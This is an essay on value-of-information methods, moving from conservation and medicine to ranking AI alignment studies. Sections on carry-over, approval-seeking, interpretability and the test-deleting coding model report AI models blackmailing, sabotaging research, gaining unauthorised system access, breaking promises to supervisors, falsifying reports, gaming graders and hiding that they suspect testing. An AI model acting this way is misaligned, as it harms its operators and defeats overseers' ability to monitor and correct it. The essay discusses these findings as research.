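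The flies did make nests fail, but the workshop's experts were too optimistic about the remedy. They had predicted that, if flies were to blame, killing them would raise the number of fledged chicks per pair from 0.07 to 0.20. A study can answer a crux correctly and still lead to a worse outcome than the decider expected, because the table's predictions about what each option will achieve may be wrong. Converse, Strobel and Barzen (2019), in *Reproductive failure in the Eastern Migratory Population*, later used new value calculations to rank explanations for chick deaths as well as nest failures.

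### How likely a change is and how much it gains

Ranking questions only by the chance that the answer will change the decision leaves out how much the change would gain. In the crane table, the explanation about costumed humans has a higher chance of changing the decision (11.9%) than disturbance does (10.0%). But confirming it would gain the manager only 0.056, compared with 0.377 for disturbance, so testing it is worth less than a fifth as much.

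Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, made this criticism of the measures then used in medicine, which counted the likelihood of a changed decision but not the payoff. In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), they write the value of a perfect answer as a product:

value of a perfect answer = chance that the best option changes × average gain when it does

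Felli and Hazen applied this to a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. Surgery followed by radiation was the best option, with an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had judged the choice sensitive to five inputs, including the risk of dying in surgery. Felli and Hazen found that learning any one of the five exactly would be worth less than 1.3 weeks. The most valuable input to learn was the chance that radiation alone would leave a patient free of disease, which was not among the five. Felli and Hazen had to choose the probability distributions themselves, based on ranges in the original analysis, so the exact figures are uncertain.

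### Calculating values in a large model

The crane table has 56 scores, few enough to calculate with in a spreadsheet. A medical or engineering model may have dozens of uncertain inputs that can each take any value in a range, so analysts usually estimate the value of a perfect answer by simulation.

The standard method has two loops. The outer loop picks many plausible values for the input of interest. For each one, the inner loop runs the model many times with random values for the other inputs and finds the highest average payoff among the options. The average of these highest payoffs is the expected payoff of choosing after learning the input. With 1,000 draws in each loop, this takes a million model runs per input.

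The result is biased upwards because choosing the highest average tends to select an option whose average is too high by chance. Suppose two options are both worth exactly 0, but the inner loop is so short that each average is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The higher of the two averages will be +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so the best option appears to be worth 0.5 on average. A longer inner loop reduces the bias but takes more computing time.

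Strong and Oakley avoid the inner loop by running the model a million times with all the inputs varying at once. They sort the runs by the input of interest and cut the sorted list into 1,000 groups of 1,000. Within a group, that input is nearly constant while the others vary, so each group replaces an inner loop. The analyst can then re-sort the same runs for the next input. For one input in their invented medical example, this method gave a value of £612.63, compared with £612.38 from a nearly exact calculation.

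The result depends on the size of the groups. With one run per group, there is nothing to average over, so the method gives the value of learning all the inputs at once, while putting all the runs in a single group gives zero. In this example, any group size from 100 to 100,000 gave a stable answer.

Regression needs fewer runs. In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) plot each option's payoff against the input and fit a smooth curve. At any input value, the option to choose is the one with the highest curve. They prefer to use the curves only to choose the option and to take its payoff from the original runs, so that errors in the curves don't directly affect the estimated payoffs. They needed only 200 runs for a flood model of the Danube.

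### Why the values don't add up

Suppose the developer expects a profit of $3 million from launching a coding assistant, and would make nothing if it didn't launch. Demand at home and demand abroad could each raise or lower the profit by $2 million, with equal chances.

If the developer learns only about demand at home, its forecast becomes $5 million or $1 million, and it launches either way. The same is true for demand abroad, so each answer is worth nothing alone, like the answers to questions A and B. But if it learns both, it has a one-in-four chance of discovering that both markets are weak and a launch would lose $1 million. Avoiding that loss makes the two answers together worth $250,000.

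If the expected profit were only $1 million, learning both answers would instead be worth less than the sum of their separate values. Either answer alone would have an even chance of preventing a $1 million loss, so it would be worth $500,000. Learning both would prevent a $3 million loss one time in four, which is worth $750,000 rather than $1 million.

In the crane study, the separate values did add up to the total, because only one explanation could be true and ruling one out never changed the best strategy. Each possible gain therefore came from confirming a single explanation. Runge and colleagues say this is rare.

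Combined effects like these can also cause errors in a shortcut that health economists once generally recommended. The shortcut treats the value of learning an input as the reduction in *expected opportunity loss*, which is how much worse the chosen option does, on average, than the option that would have been best in hindsight. Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues (2006), in *Identifying key parameters in cost-effectiveness analysis using value of information*, showed that the shortcut gives biased values and ranks inputs incorrectly.

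An analyst who calculates the reduction by fixing the input at its average can easily make this mistake. Suppose the coding assistant also has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million lawsuit, and the expected profit is still $3 million with that risk included.

| Question | True value alone | Value by fixing the input at its average |
|---|---|---|
| Demand at home | $0 | $196,000 |
| Demand abroad | $0 | $196,000 |
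| Lawsuit | $136,000 | $82,000 |

The shortcut holds home demand at its average, which excludes every case in which both markets are weak. It therefore assigns this one question a gain that requires answers to two. It also ranks the lawsuit last, although that is the only question worth studying on its own.

### What engineers find when they compare rankings

Engineers often rank uncertain inputs by how much they affect a model's output. The *first-order Sobol' index* of an input is the average share of the output's variance that learning the input's value would remove. Straub and colleagues compared this index with decision value in several cases.

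The two rankings are identical when the decision has quadratic loss, like the funder's choice of how to split a research budget. They also agreed in an invented example where an engineer could choose any strength for a flood defence. Uncertainty about the strength ranked first on both measures, followed by uncertainty about the typical flood load and then about the cost of a failure.

For a hypothetical decision about whether to build one flood basin on the Danube, the order was the same but the gaps were very different.

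| Uncertain input | Sobol' index | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect flood damage | 0.34 | €215,000 |
| Height of the dikes | 0.05 | €200 |
| Flow through a broken dike | 0.01 | €0 |

The basin's expected net benefit was €6.8 million at a discount rate of 2% a year. At 1%, future benefits count for more, and the net benefit rises to €27.7 million. Building the basin is then so clearly worthwhile that all the decision values drop to practically zero, while the Sobol' indices stay the same.

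Sobol' indices and decision values differed most in a study by Straub and colleagues of where to bury Switzerland's nuclear waste. The study modeled the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years at each of three sites. The rate at which the rock is rising had a large Sobol' index at all three, but its decision value was zero because the same site was safest at any plausible rate. Even learning the value of every input would not have changed the choice. The model covered only one of the 13 criteria for choosing a site, so research on the others might still have affected the final decision.

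An analysis that covers only the currently favoured option can also miss a valuable question. In another of their invented examples, an engineer chooses between three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The middle one is best on current evidence. Learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, €459,000, because the engineer should switch to it if it is stronger than expected. A variance-based study of the middle system would give that unknown a score of zero. Similarly, the most valuable input in the cancer example was about radiation alone, a treatment the analysis had rejected.

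Straub and colleagues also separate what a study could reveal from what is random. In the example of the three systems, knowing the highest future load would be worth €1.88 million, more than twice as much as knowing everything else, but they leave it out of the ranking because no study can reveal it in advance.

### What carries over to alignment

The refuge manager had seven strategies to choose from and a clear measure of success, the number of chicks that fledged. The cancer analysts had a set of treatments, an agreed way to measure survival, and a model linking treatment to survival. People who rank alignment cruxes often have none of these. They may not have listed the options, they disagree about what "aligned" means, and no accepted model predicts how a finding about hidden aims, for example, would change the results of different policies.

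Each gap can distort the ranking. An option missing from the list can make a useful question look worthless, as question A did until the developer considered a limited release. People who want different outcomes will value the same answer differently. Predictions made without a tested model are guesses. The crane experts knew the birds well, but their guess about killing flies was wrong.

Runge and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that you need to know a lot about a system to work out what to learn about it. They argue that anyone choosing rationally under uncertainty already relies on a list of options, some possible explanations and a prediction for each combination, so doing the analysis only means writing these down. That is a fair reply, but the predictions may still be guesses, and writing them down doesn't make them more accurate.

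The better argument for a rough table is that removing a question takes much less accuracy than ranking the rest. Suppose a developer's coding model sometimes deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug. The developer can try only one remedy and has four possible explanations, each with an invented weight and score out of 10.

| Why the model deletes tests | Weight | Retrain with better rewards | Filter the training data | Rewrite the instructions |
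|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded passing tests by any means | 40% | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Training rewarded finishing quickly | 35% | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| It copied habits from human code | 15% | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| It misreads the instructions | 10% | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The two most likely explanations each blame a different kind of reward. Retraining is the best remedy for both, and it remains the best choice if either one is ruled out. This would still be true if every score in the table were wrong by one point in the least favourable direction. The developer can therefore skip testing either explanation, even though researchers might spend months arguing about which is correct. Testing whether the model copied human habits is worth 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, and testing whether it misreads the instructions is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The second value could fall to zero if the scores were slightly different.

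Someone who doesn't trust even rough scores could use the checklist in Runge's 2020 talk. It covers whether resolving the uncertainty would change the decision, how uncertain the answer is, and how far research could reduce that uncertainty at a reasonable cost.

The approach suits decisions like the choice of a remedy, where the developer can retrain the model, see whether it still deletes tests and correct the table. It is much weaker for a decision about a long international pause, because the options are vague and the results may take decades to appear. A wrong prediction could stay in the table for just as long.

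### Whether the rankings changed what people studied

The crane trial tested the explanation that the workshop had ranked first, but it is unclear whether the ranking led to the trial. Black flies were already the leading suspect, and the International Crane Foundation's account doesn't mention the analysis. Barzen and colleagues also tested the effects of captivity and the birds' inexperience. Inexperience resembles the "too young" explanation, which the workshop's analysis had found was worth almost nothing to test. The trial did not include human disturbance, which ranked second in that analysis.

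In *Using the value of information to improve conservation decision making*, Bolam, Grainger and colleagues (2019) reviewed published applications of value-of-information analysis and could not tell whether, or how, the papers had influenced management. In medicine, Minelli and Baio (2015) wrote in *Value of Information* that experts still set most research priorities by consensus and that funders rarely assessed value for money formally.

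The most direct test comes from SWOG, a large network that runs cancer trials. Its executive committee scored nine trial proposals, saw estimates of each trial's value, and then scored the proposals again. The estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. The committee changed its scores for eight of the nine proposals, which also changed their ranking. When asked about adding such estimates to the review process, 42% of respondents were in favour and 41% were neutral.

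Some scores might have changed on a second look anyway, and a new score doesn't necessarily mean the network ran a different trial. PCORI, the US research funder that supported the work, also cautions that the committee's membership changed during the project, so it was hard to tell whether members' opinions of the method had changed.

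## Choosing which alignment studies to run, with a worked ranking

SWOG's committee was scoring specific trials, and a trial can give the wrong answer, as can an alignment study. In the developer's release decision, question C was worth 0.5 because a "yes" would stop a bad release, but that figure assumed the study's answer would always be right.

### What an imperfect study is worth

The value of a study has the same formula as decision value, with the study's result in place of the true answer:

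value of a study = sum over results k of P(k) × max V(a, wₖ) − max V(a, u)

Here P(k) is the chance of result k, wₖ is the risk after that result and u is the current risk.

Question C is whether the model misbehaves when unwatched. The developer puts the chance of a "yes" at 5%. The risk is now 6%, and it would rise to 20% after a "yes" or fall to 5.26% after a "no". The threshold for release is 10%. Suppose a study gives a positive result 80% of the time if the true answer is "yes" and 5% of the time if it is "no".

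1. The chance of a positive result is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%.
2. Only 0.04 / 0.0875 = 46% of positive results are correct.
3. The risk after a positive result is 0.457 × 20% + 0.543 × 5.26% = 12.0%.
4. That is above the threshold, so the developer holds the model back and avoids an expected loss of 2. The study is worth 0.0875 × 2 = 0.175.

A fairly good study is therefore worth about a third as much as a perfect answer. If the false positive rate is 10% instead of 5%, a positive result raises the estimated risk only to 9.6%. The developer would release the model anyway, so the study would be worth nothing.

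When a positive result would stop the release, the formula simplifies to

value of a study = s × c × B − f × (1 − c) × F

where s is the share of true "yes" cases that the study detects, f is the rate of false positives and c is the chance of a "yes". B is the loss avoided by stopping a release after a true "yes" (10 here), and F is the payoff given up by stopping one after a true "no" (4.74). If the result is negative, the developer should ignore the study, and its value is zero.

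For question C, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.225. Eliminating false positives would add 0.225 to the study's value, while detecting every true "yes" would add only 0.1. When a "yes" is rare, most cases a study examines are true "no" cases, so even a low false positive rate greatly reduces the study's value.

An easy improvement is to repeat the study after a positive result and hold the model back only if the second result is also positive. If the errors are independent, this raises the study's value from 0.175 to 0.31, and raises the value of the study with 10% false positives from 0 to 0.275. But the errors may well not be independent, because a model that recognises the test the first time will probably recognise it again, and the same reviewers may misread the same instruction twice.

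### Four questions a developer might study

Suppose the developer is considering studies of four questions that could matter to its release:

- **Carry-over:** does alignment training fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations?
- **Approval:** does reinforcement learning make models seek their grader's approval?
- **Translation:** can tools that translate a model's internal activity into text become a reliable main defence?
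- **Teams:** do teams of AI agents act less safely than single agents?

Published evidence about other companies' models can help the developer estimate how likely each answer is, but a study for this release would have to test the developer's own model.

### Whether alignment training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail by older Claude models mainly to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. They think that when a model had to act alone in a fictional company, it fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

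They then compared ways of filling the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
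| More examples with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 3 million | 19% |

Showing the model the right action helped surprisingly little unless the examples also gave good reasons for it. In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through further training.

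So alignment training can carry over to some unfamiliar situations, and how well depends heavily on the method. Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover, and later events suggest this caution was justified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The evaluators had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

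Anthropic blamed its operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had been using the improved training methods since Claude Opus 4.5, which came before Mythos 5. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

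### Whether training makes models seek approval

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many outputs, and training strengthens those that score highly with a usually automated grader. The model may learn to do the task well or to work out what the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this second outcome, *reward-seeking*, from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Suppose a model refrains from cheating on a coding test only because the grader might detect it. It is a reward-seeker but not a reward hacker, and on that test it looks the same as a model that aims to do the task well.

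Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, try to tell these models apart by changing what they believe about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is

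gap = log-odds of the style when the grader prefers it − log-odds of the style when leadership prefers it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give two parties opposing preferences because, in early trials with only one party, the models assumed that everyone else shared that party's preference.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. But on three of the four tests, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but a developer using the method should still allow for false positives.

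They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later snapshots sided more with the grader, while preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

The most striking result came from a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had said it rewards honesty. For the early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds therefore grew from 0.7 to 4.2 during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed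 the same pattern.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 was trained differently from the model in the original study, and nobody yet knows which differences matter.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers one theoretical possibility. It applies the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In a simple simulation of reinforcement learning, a trait that earned no reward of its own became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and less common if it accompanied bad ones. It could not spread if no available action displayed it.

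In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because guessing what the grader wants works in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment doesn't help in the others. With enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, generalises this argument in a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

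This is in tension with the carry-over results. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding varied instructions and unused tools to their safety training made alignment improve faster on unfamiliar tests. Both findings could be right, since a developer can vary its safety exercises without varying the environments that teach a model to score well at coding. But a developer that makes all its training more varied might reduce one problem and worsen the other.

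### Whether tools can translate internal activity reliably

*Interpretability* research tries to explain what happens inside a model. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations, that a person can't read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe the activations in words and another to reconstruct them from that description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important tends to score badly.

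In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool exposed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Developers need this information when deciding how far to trust a good test result. AI investigators with the tool also did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

The weakness is that training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second model, whether or not they are true. The descriptions became more informative during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the audit findings in other ways, but it isn't practical to check every alert independently when a monitor runs all day. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses such tools in its production monitors, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

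A "yes" to the translation question would be good news, unlike a "yes" to the other three. What counts as a "yes" also needs a definition. For example, the developer might plant 1,000 examples of misbehaviour that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal, and require the tool to catch at least 990 of them while flagging no more than one in 1,000 harmless tasks.

### Whether teams act less safely

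A developer may test one copy of its model at a time, while its customers run several together. A team could be less safe than a single agent if each member leaves the checking to the others, or safer if the agents catch each other's mistakes.

To find out, the developer could plant a problem in each task, such as a customer's password left in a shared file, give the same tasks to single agents and to teams, and count how often nobody reports the problem. The size of the difference between the two rates matters as well as its direction, because a team only slightly less careful than a single agent would hardly change the risk of a release.

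### Ranking the questions for the release

The payoffs are still +10 for releasing a safe model, −90 for releasing an unsafe one and 0 for holding back. The cautious developer in the last column has payoffs of +5 and −95, so its threshold is 5%. All the probabilities are invented for illustration, and each pair of risks averages to the current 6%.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Value to developer | Value to cautious developer |
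|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over fails | 20% | 20% | 2.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Model seeks approval | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Translation is reliable | 25% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 0 | 0.875 |
| Teams are less safe | 60% | 8% | 3% | 0 | 0.8 |

If carry-over fails, a release has an expected payoff of 10 − 20 = −10. Knowing this in advance avoids that loss 20% of the time, which is worth 2.0. A "yes" on approval gives an expected payoff of −3, and avoiding that 30% of the time is worth 0.9. No answer about translation or teams raises the risk above 10%, so neither question is worth anything to this developer.

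The cautious developer holds the model back on current evidence, so only reassuring answers have any value. Finding that carry-over succeeds would allow a release with an expected payoff of 2.5, so the question is worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. Every question now has some value because each has an answer that would bring the risk below 5%.

The developer is least sure about teams, with 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and most sure about carry-over, with 0.72. Ranking by uncertainty would therefore put teams first, though that question is worthless, and carry-over last, though it is the most valuable. Ranking by expected belief change gives the same order as the table, with scores of 0.048 bits for carry-over, 0.024 for approval, 0.011 for translation and 0.008 for teams.

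The carry-over question's lead is fairly safe. If the risk after a "yes" stays at 20%, the approval question would overtake it only if the developer put the chance of that "yes" below 9%. The approval question's value is less secure because a "yes" to it raises the risk to only three points above the threshold. A developer with a threshold of 13% or more would gain nothing from answering it.

### Time, accuracy and cost

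A carry-over study needs new situations that don't resemble the developer's training or tests, and these take time to build. A study of approval can follow a published method. Suppose the carry-over study has a 30% chance of producing an answer before the release decision, and the approval study has an 80% chance. If a late answer is worth nothing, the values fall to 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 for carry-over and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for approval, so approval now ranks first.

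The developer can move the deadline. If the carry-over study is unfinished on decision day but certain to finish soon, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than 2.0. With the release four weeks away, estimating the cost of a postponement might be more useful than improving either study.

These figures also assume that both studies give perfect answers. If each detects 80% of true "yes" cases and wrongly reports "yes" in 5% of true "no" cases, the value of a timely answer falls to 1.3 for carry-over and 0.475 for approval. After allowing for delay, carry-over is worth 0.39 and approval 0.38. Errors reduce the value of approval more because stopping a release saves only 3 when the true answer is "yes" but loses 7 when it is "no".

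Finally, the developer should subtract each study's cost in the same units. Suppose one unit is worth $1 million, so that a safe release brings in $10 million. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each o3 snapshot for their coding-style tests, which suggests that a thorough study of approval could be expensive. If the approval study costs $400,000 and the carry-over study costs $100,000, their final values are −0.02 and 0.29. The developer should run the carry-over study and skip the approval study unless it can find a cheaper version. Costs should also include the value of the work the researchers would otherwise have done, which for a small safety team may matter more than the computing bill.

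| After allowing for | Carry-over | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (perfect, free and on time) | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Delay | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Delay and errors | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Delay, errors and cost | 0.29 | −0.02 |

If the developer can afford both studies, it shouldn't simply add their values. A model that behaves well only to please a grader may well misbehave when it sees no grader, so a "yes" to one question makes a "yes" to the other more likely. Once the developer knows one answer, learning the other may add little.

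### What the ranking leaves out

Some studies produce a remedy as well as an answer. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know why their models misbehaved, and they also found training methods that Anthropic now uses. Suppose the carry-over study would reveal a retraining method that lowers the payoff by 1 unit and reduces the risk from 20% to 4% in a model with the problem. After a "yes", the developer could retrain the model and release it for an expected payoff of 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, instead of holding it back for a payoff of 0. The value of a perfect study would rise from 2.0 to 3.0.

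But if the developer already has the remedy, the question becomes *less* valuable. The developer could retrain the model without running any study and expect a payoff of 6.2, assuming that retraining does nothing to a model without the problem. Knowing the answer would raise the expected payoff to 7.0 by letting the developer avoid unnecessary retraining, so the answer is worth only 0.8. The same could happen with the teams question. If the developer already knew that putting one agent in charge of safety made teams more careful, and doing so had little downside, it could recommend this to every customer without first measuring how badly its own model behaves in teams.

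A ranking also misses results that aren't among the listed answers. The evaluations behind Anthropic's three incidents were meant to test cybersecurity skills, but a misconfigured environment left the models connected to the internet, and what they did there exposed problems with their alignment. Nobody scoring those evaluations beforehand would have listed that result.

Even rare surprises can be worth a lot. Suppose a study of teams has a 2% chance of uncovering something unexpected that puts the risk at 40%. A release would then have an expected payoff of −30, so that chance adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 to the value of a study that previously scored zero. Nobody can estimate such a chance well, but it is probably higher in a study that gives models realistic work and observes them than in one that measures whether they prefer single or double quotation marks.

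The listed answers may be too narrow. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on AIs that care specifically about reward overlooks similar motivations that are at least about as plausible. For example, an AI that wanted above all to be deployed might also behave well whenever it thought someone was evaluating it. A "no" to the approval question might not rule out such an AI, so the risk after a "no" should perhaps be higher than 3%.

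Some results also stop applying when a new model is released. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable.

An answer that applies to several releases can be worth more in total than one that ranks higher for the present release. Suppose the cautious developer plans four similar releases. An answer about carry-over applies only to the first model, so it is worth 2.0. If a reliable translation tool would work on all four, learning whether it exists is worth up to 4 × 0.875 = 3.5. Before relying on that total, the developer should estimate how likely the tool is to keep working on a model with a different design or training.

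### How an interpretability team chose

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think.

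Two of Lindsey's reasons concern decisions Anthropic already faces. The company needs to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use, and after incidents like those in its cybersecurity evaluations, it must work out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Another reason is timing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If monitors that read a model's text are becoming less useful, a replacement in five years may come too late.

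The strength of that last argument depends on when people will make the important decisions. In this example with invented numbers, a team chooses between building a monitor and pursuing a full theory of how models work. The monitor would be worth 3 and has a 60% chance of being ready within 18 months. If it isn't ready by then, it never will be. The theory would be worth 20 but has only a 5% chance of being ready within 18 months and a 30% chance within five years.

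| When the important decision comes | Monitor | Full theory |
|---|---|---|
| In 18 months | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| In five years | 1.8 | 6.0 |

The monitor is the better choice only if the chance that the decision comes in five years, rather than in 18 months, is below 16%. If the theory's chance of success within five years were 15% instead of 30%, that threshold would rise to 40%. Two researchers who agree about how urgent AI safety is could therefore disagree about the theory because only one of them thinks a full explanation of neural networks is achievable. Lindsey's team has found a complete account difficult and translation more tractable, which is evidence for the monitor.

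There is still a good case for longer-term research. A ranking can include only the decisions people have thought of, and basic discoveries often matter to decisions nobody anticipated. General knowledge of how models work may also outlast knowledge about one model. The short-term tools need checking too, because a translation tool's training doesn't directly reward truth. Researchers need independent ways to tell when its descriptions are wrong, and basic research into the mechanisms it describes may provide some of them.

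The best choice also depends on who is choosing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that stand directly in the way of AI going well. One of the team's principles was to pick problems that suited its comparative advantage. A team inside an AI company can study unreleased models and investigate incidents as they happen, which few outsiders can do. The company also has its own reasons to pay for tools it needs for its next release.

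A university group or an independent funder has less access to those models and no release date to meet. If the large companies' teams are moving towards work that produces useful results within 18 months, an extra researcher on a five-year question probably adds more than before, because fewer people are working on it. Lindsey's team has kept some basic research on how models think and how training generalises, rather than moving entirely to short-term work. For Anthropic, that seems more sensible than putting everyone on the highest-scoring project.

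## Whether people change their minds as they said they would

The developer chose to study whether its alignment training carries over to unfamiliar situations because it predicted that a failure would raise its estimate of the risk from 6% to 20% and stop the release. The chance of a failure was 20%. If the developer would actually raise its estimate only to 8% after a failure and release the model anyway, the study was worth nothing, however well the researchers ran it. Every score for a crux depends on a similar prediction, which can be wrong.

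### What a rational record looks like

The consistency rule for conditional forecasts implies that a rational forecaster's next change should average zero. The developer will probably lower its forecast after the study, because success has an 80% chance, but the less likely rise to 20% is large enough to offset the small fall to 2.5% on average. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a *martingale*.

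Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a second requirement, which concerns how far the forecasts move. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. For a series of forecasts from p₀ to pₜ,

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²

uncertainty removed = p₀(1 − p₀) − pₜ(1 − pₜ)

On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the uncertainty removed. In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both are heads. The forecast starts at 25%. Half the time the first toss is a tail, the forecast drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16 (0.25²). Otherwise the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16 (0.25² + 0.5²). The average is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75).

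The developer's numbers pass this test. The expected movement from the carry-over study is 0.2 × 0.14² + 0.8 × 0.035² = 0.0049, which equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This average squared change is also the quadratic version of expected belief change. So people who score a crux are predicting how much their beliefs will change, and someone can later compare that prediction with the actual change.

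People change their beliefs too much for what they learn if they overreact to news or forget what they knew before it, and too little if they underreact or cling to their first opinion. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found that beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices on a large sports betting market came close to passing the test after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

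*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. If that holds for AI, people will react too much to the weekly news and too little to the rare result that should change their minds.

### Why the test is hard to use on AI risk

For a single step from p to q, the movement minus the uncertainty removed is (2p − 1)(p − q). When p is close to zero, this is almost exactly q − p, the rise in the forecast. The test therefore mostly checks whether the sceptics' tiny forecasts drift upwards. A rational sceptic's forecast will usually fall slowly as the danger fails to appear, with a small chance of a large jump. After twenty quiet years of falling forecasts, the test would find too little movement, even though the forecasts would be consistent with rationality.

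Careless reporting also looks like overreaction. Suppose a panellist's monthly answers vary at random by about five percentage points around their real belief. This adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the movement each month, or 0.3 over five years. Even a forecaster who started at 50% should average only 0.25 in total movement.

The same problem affects a simpler check that *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses on AI agents. The check plots each change in belief against the belief before it. A rational agent's line is flat, a rising line means the agent is becoming entrenched, and a falling line means it overreacts. But a reported belief that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, so noise tilts the line downwards.

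One person's record rarely proves much. For someone who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's bound rejects rationality with 95% confidence only if movement exceeds 2.69, more than ten times the expected amount.

Changes in forecast dates are even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin show that even an erratic series of expected values isn't evidence of irrationality unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was. A rational forecaster's dates can also slip. Somebody who gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving each year expects it in ten years, and will push the date back by a year every year it doesn't arrive. The 10% chance each year that it arrives nine years earlier than expected balances those delays.

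### A promised update is a forecast

A forecaster could pass all these tests and still not react to a particular result as it said it would. When the developer says it would put the risk at 20% after a failure, it is forecasting its own opinion. It has to guess what the failure will look like, how convincing it will find the evidence and what else it will have learned by then.

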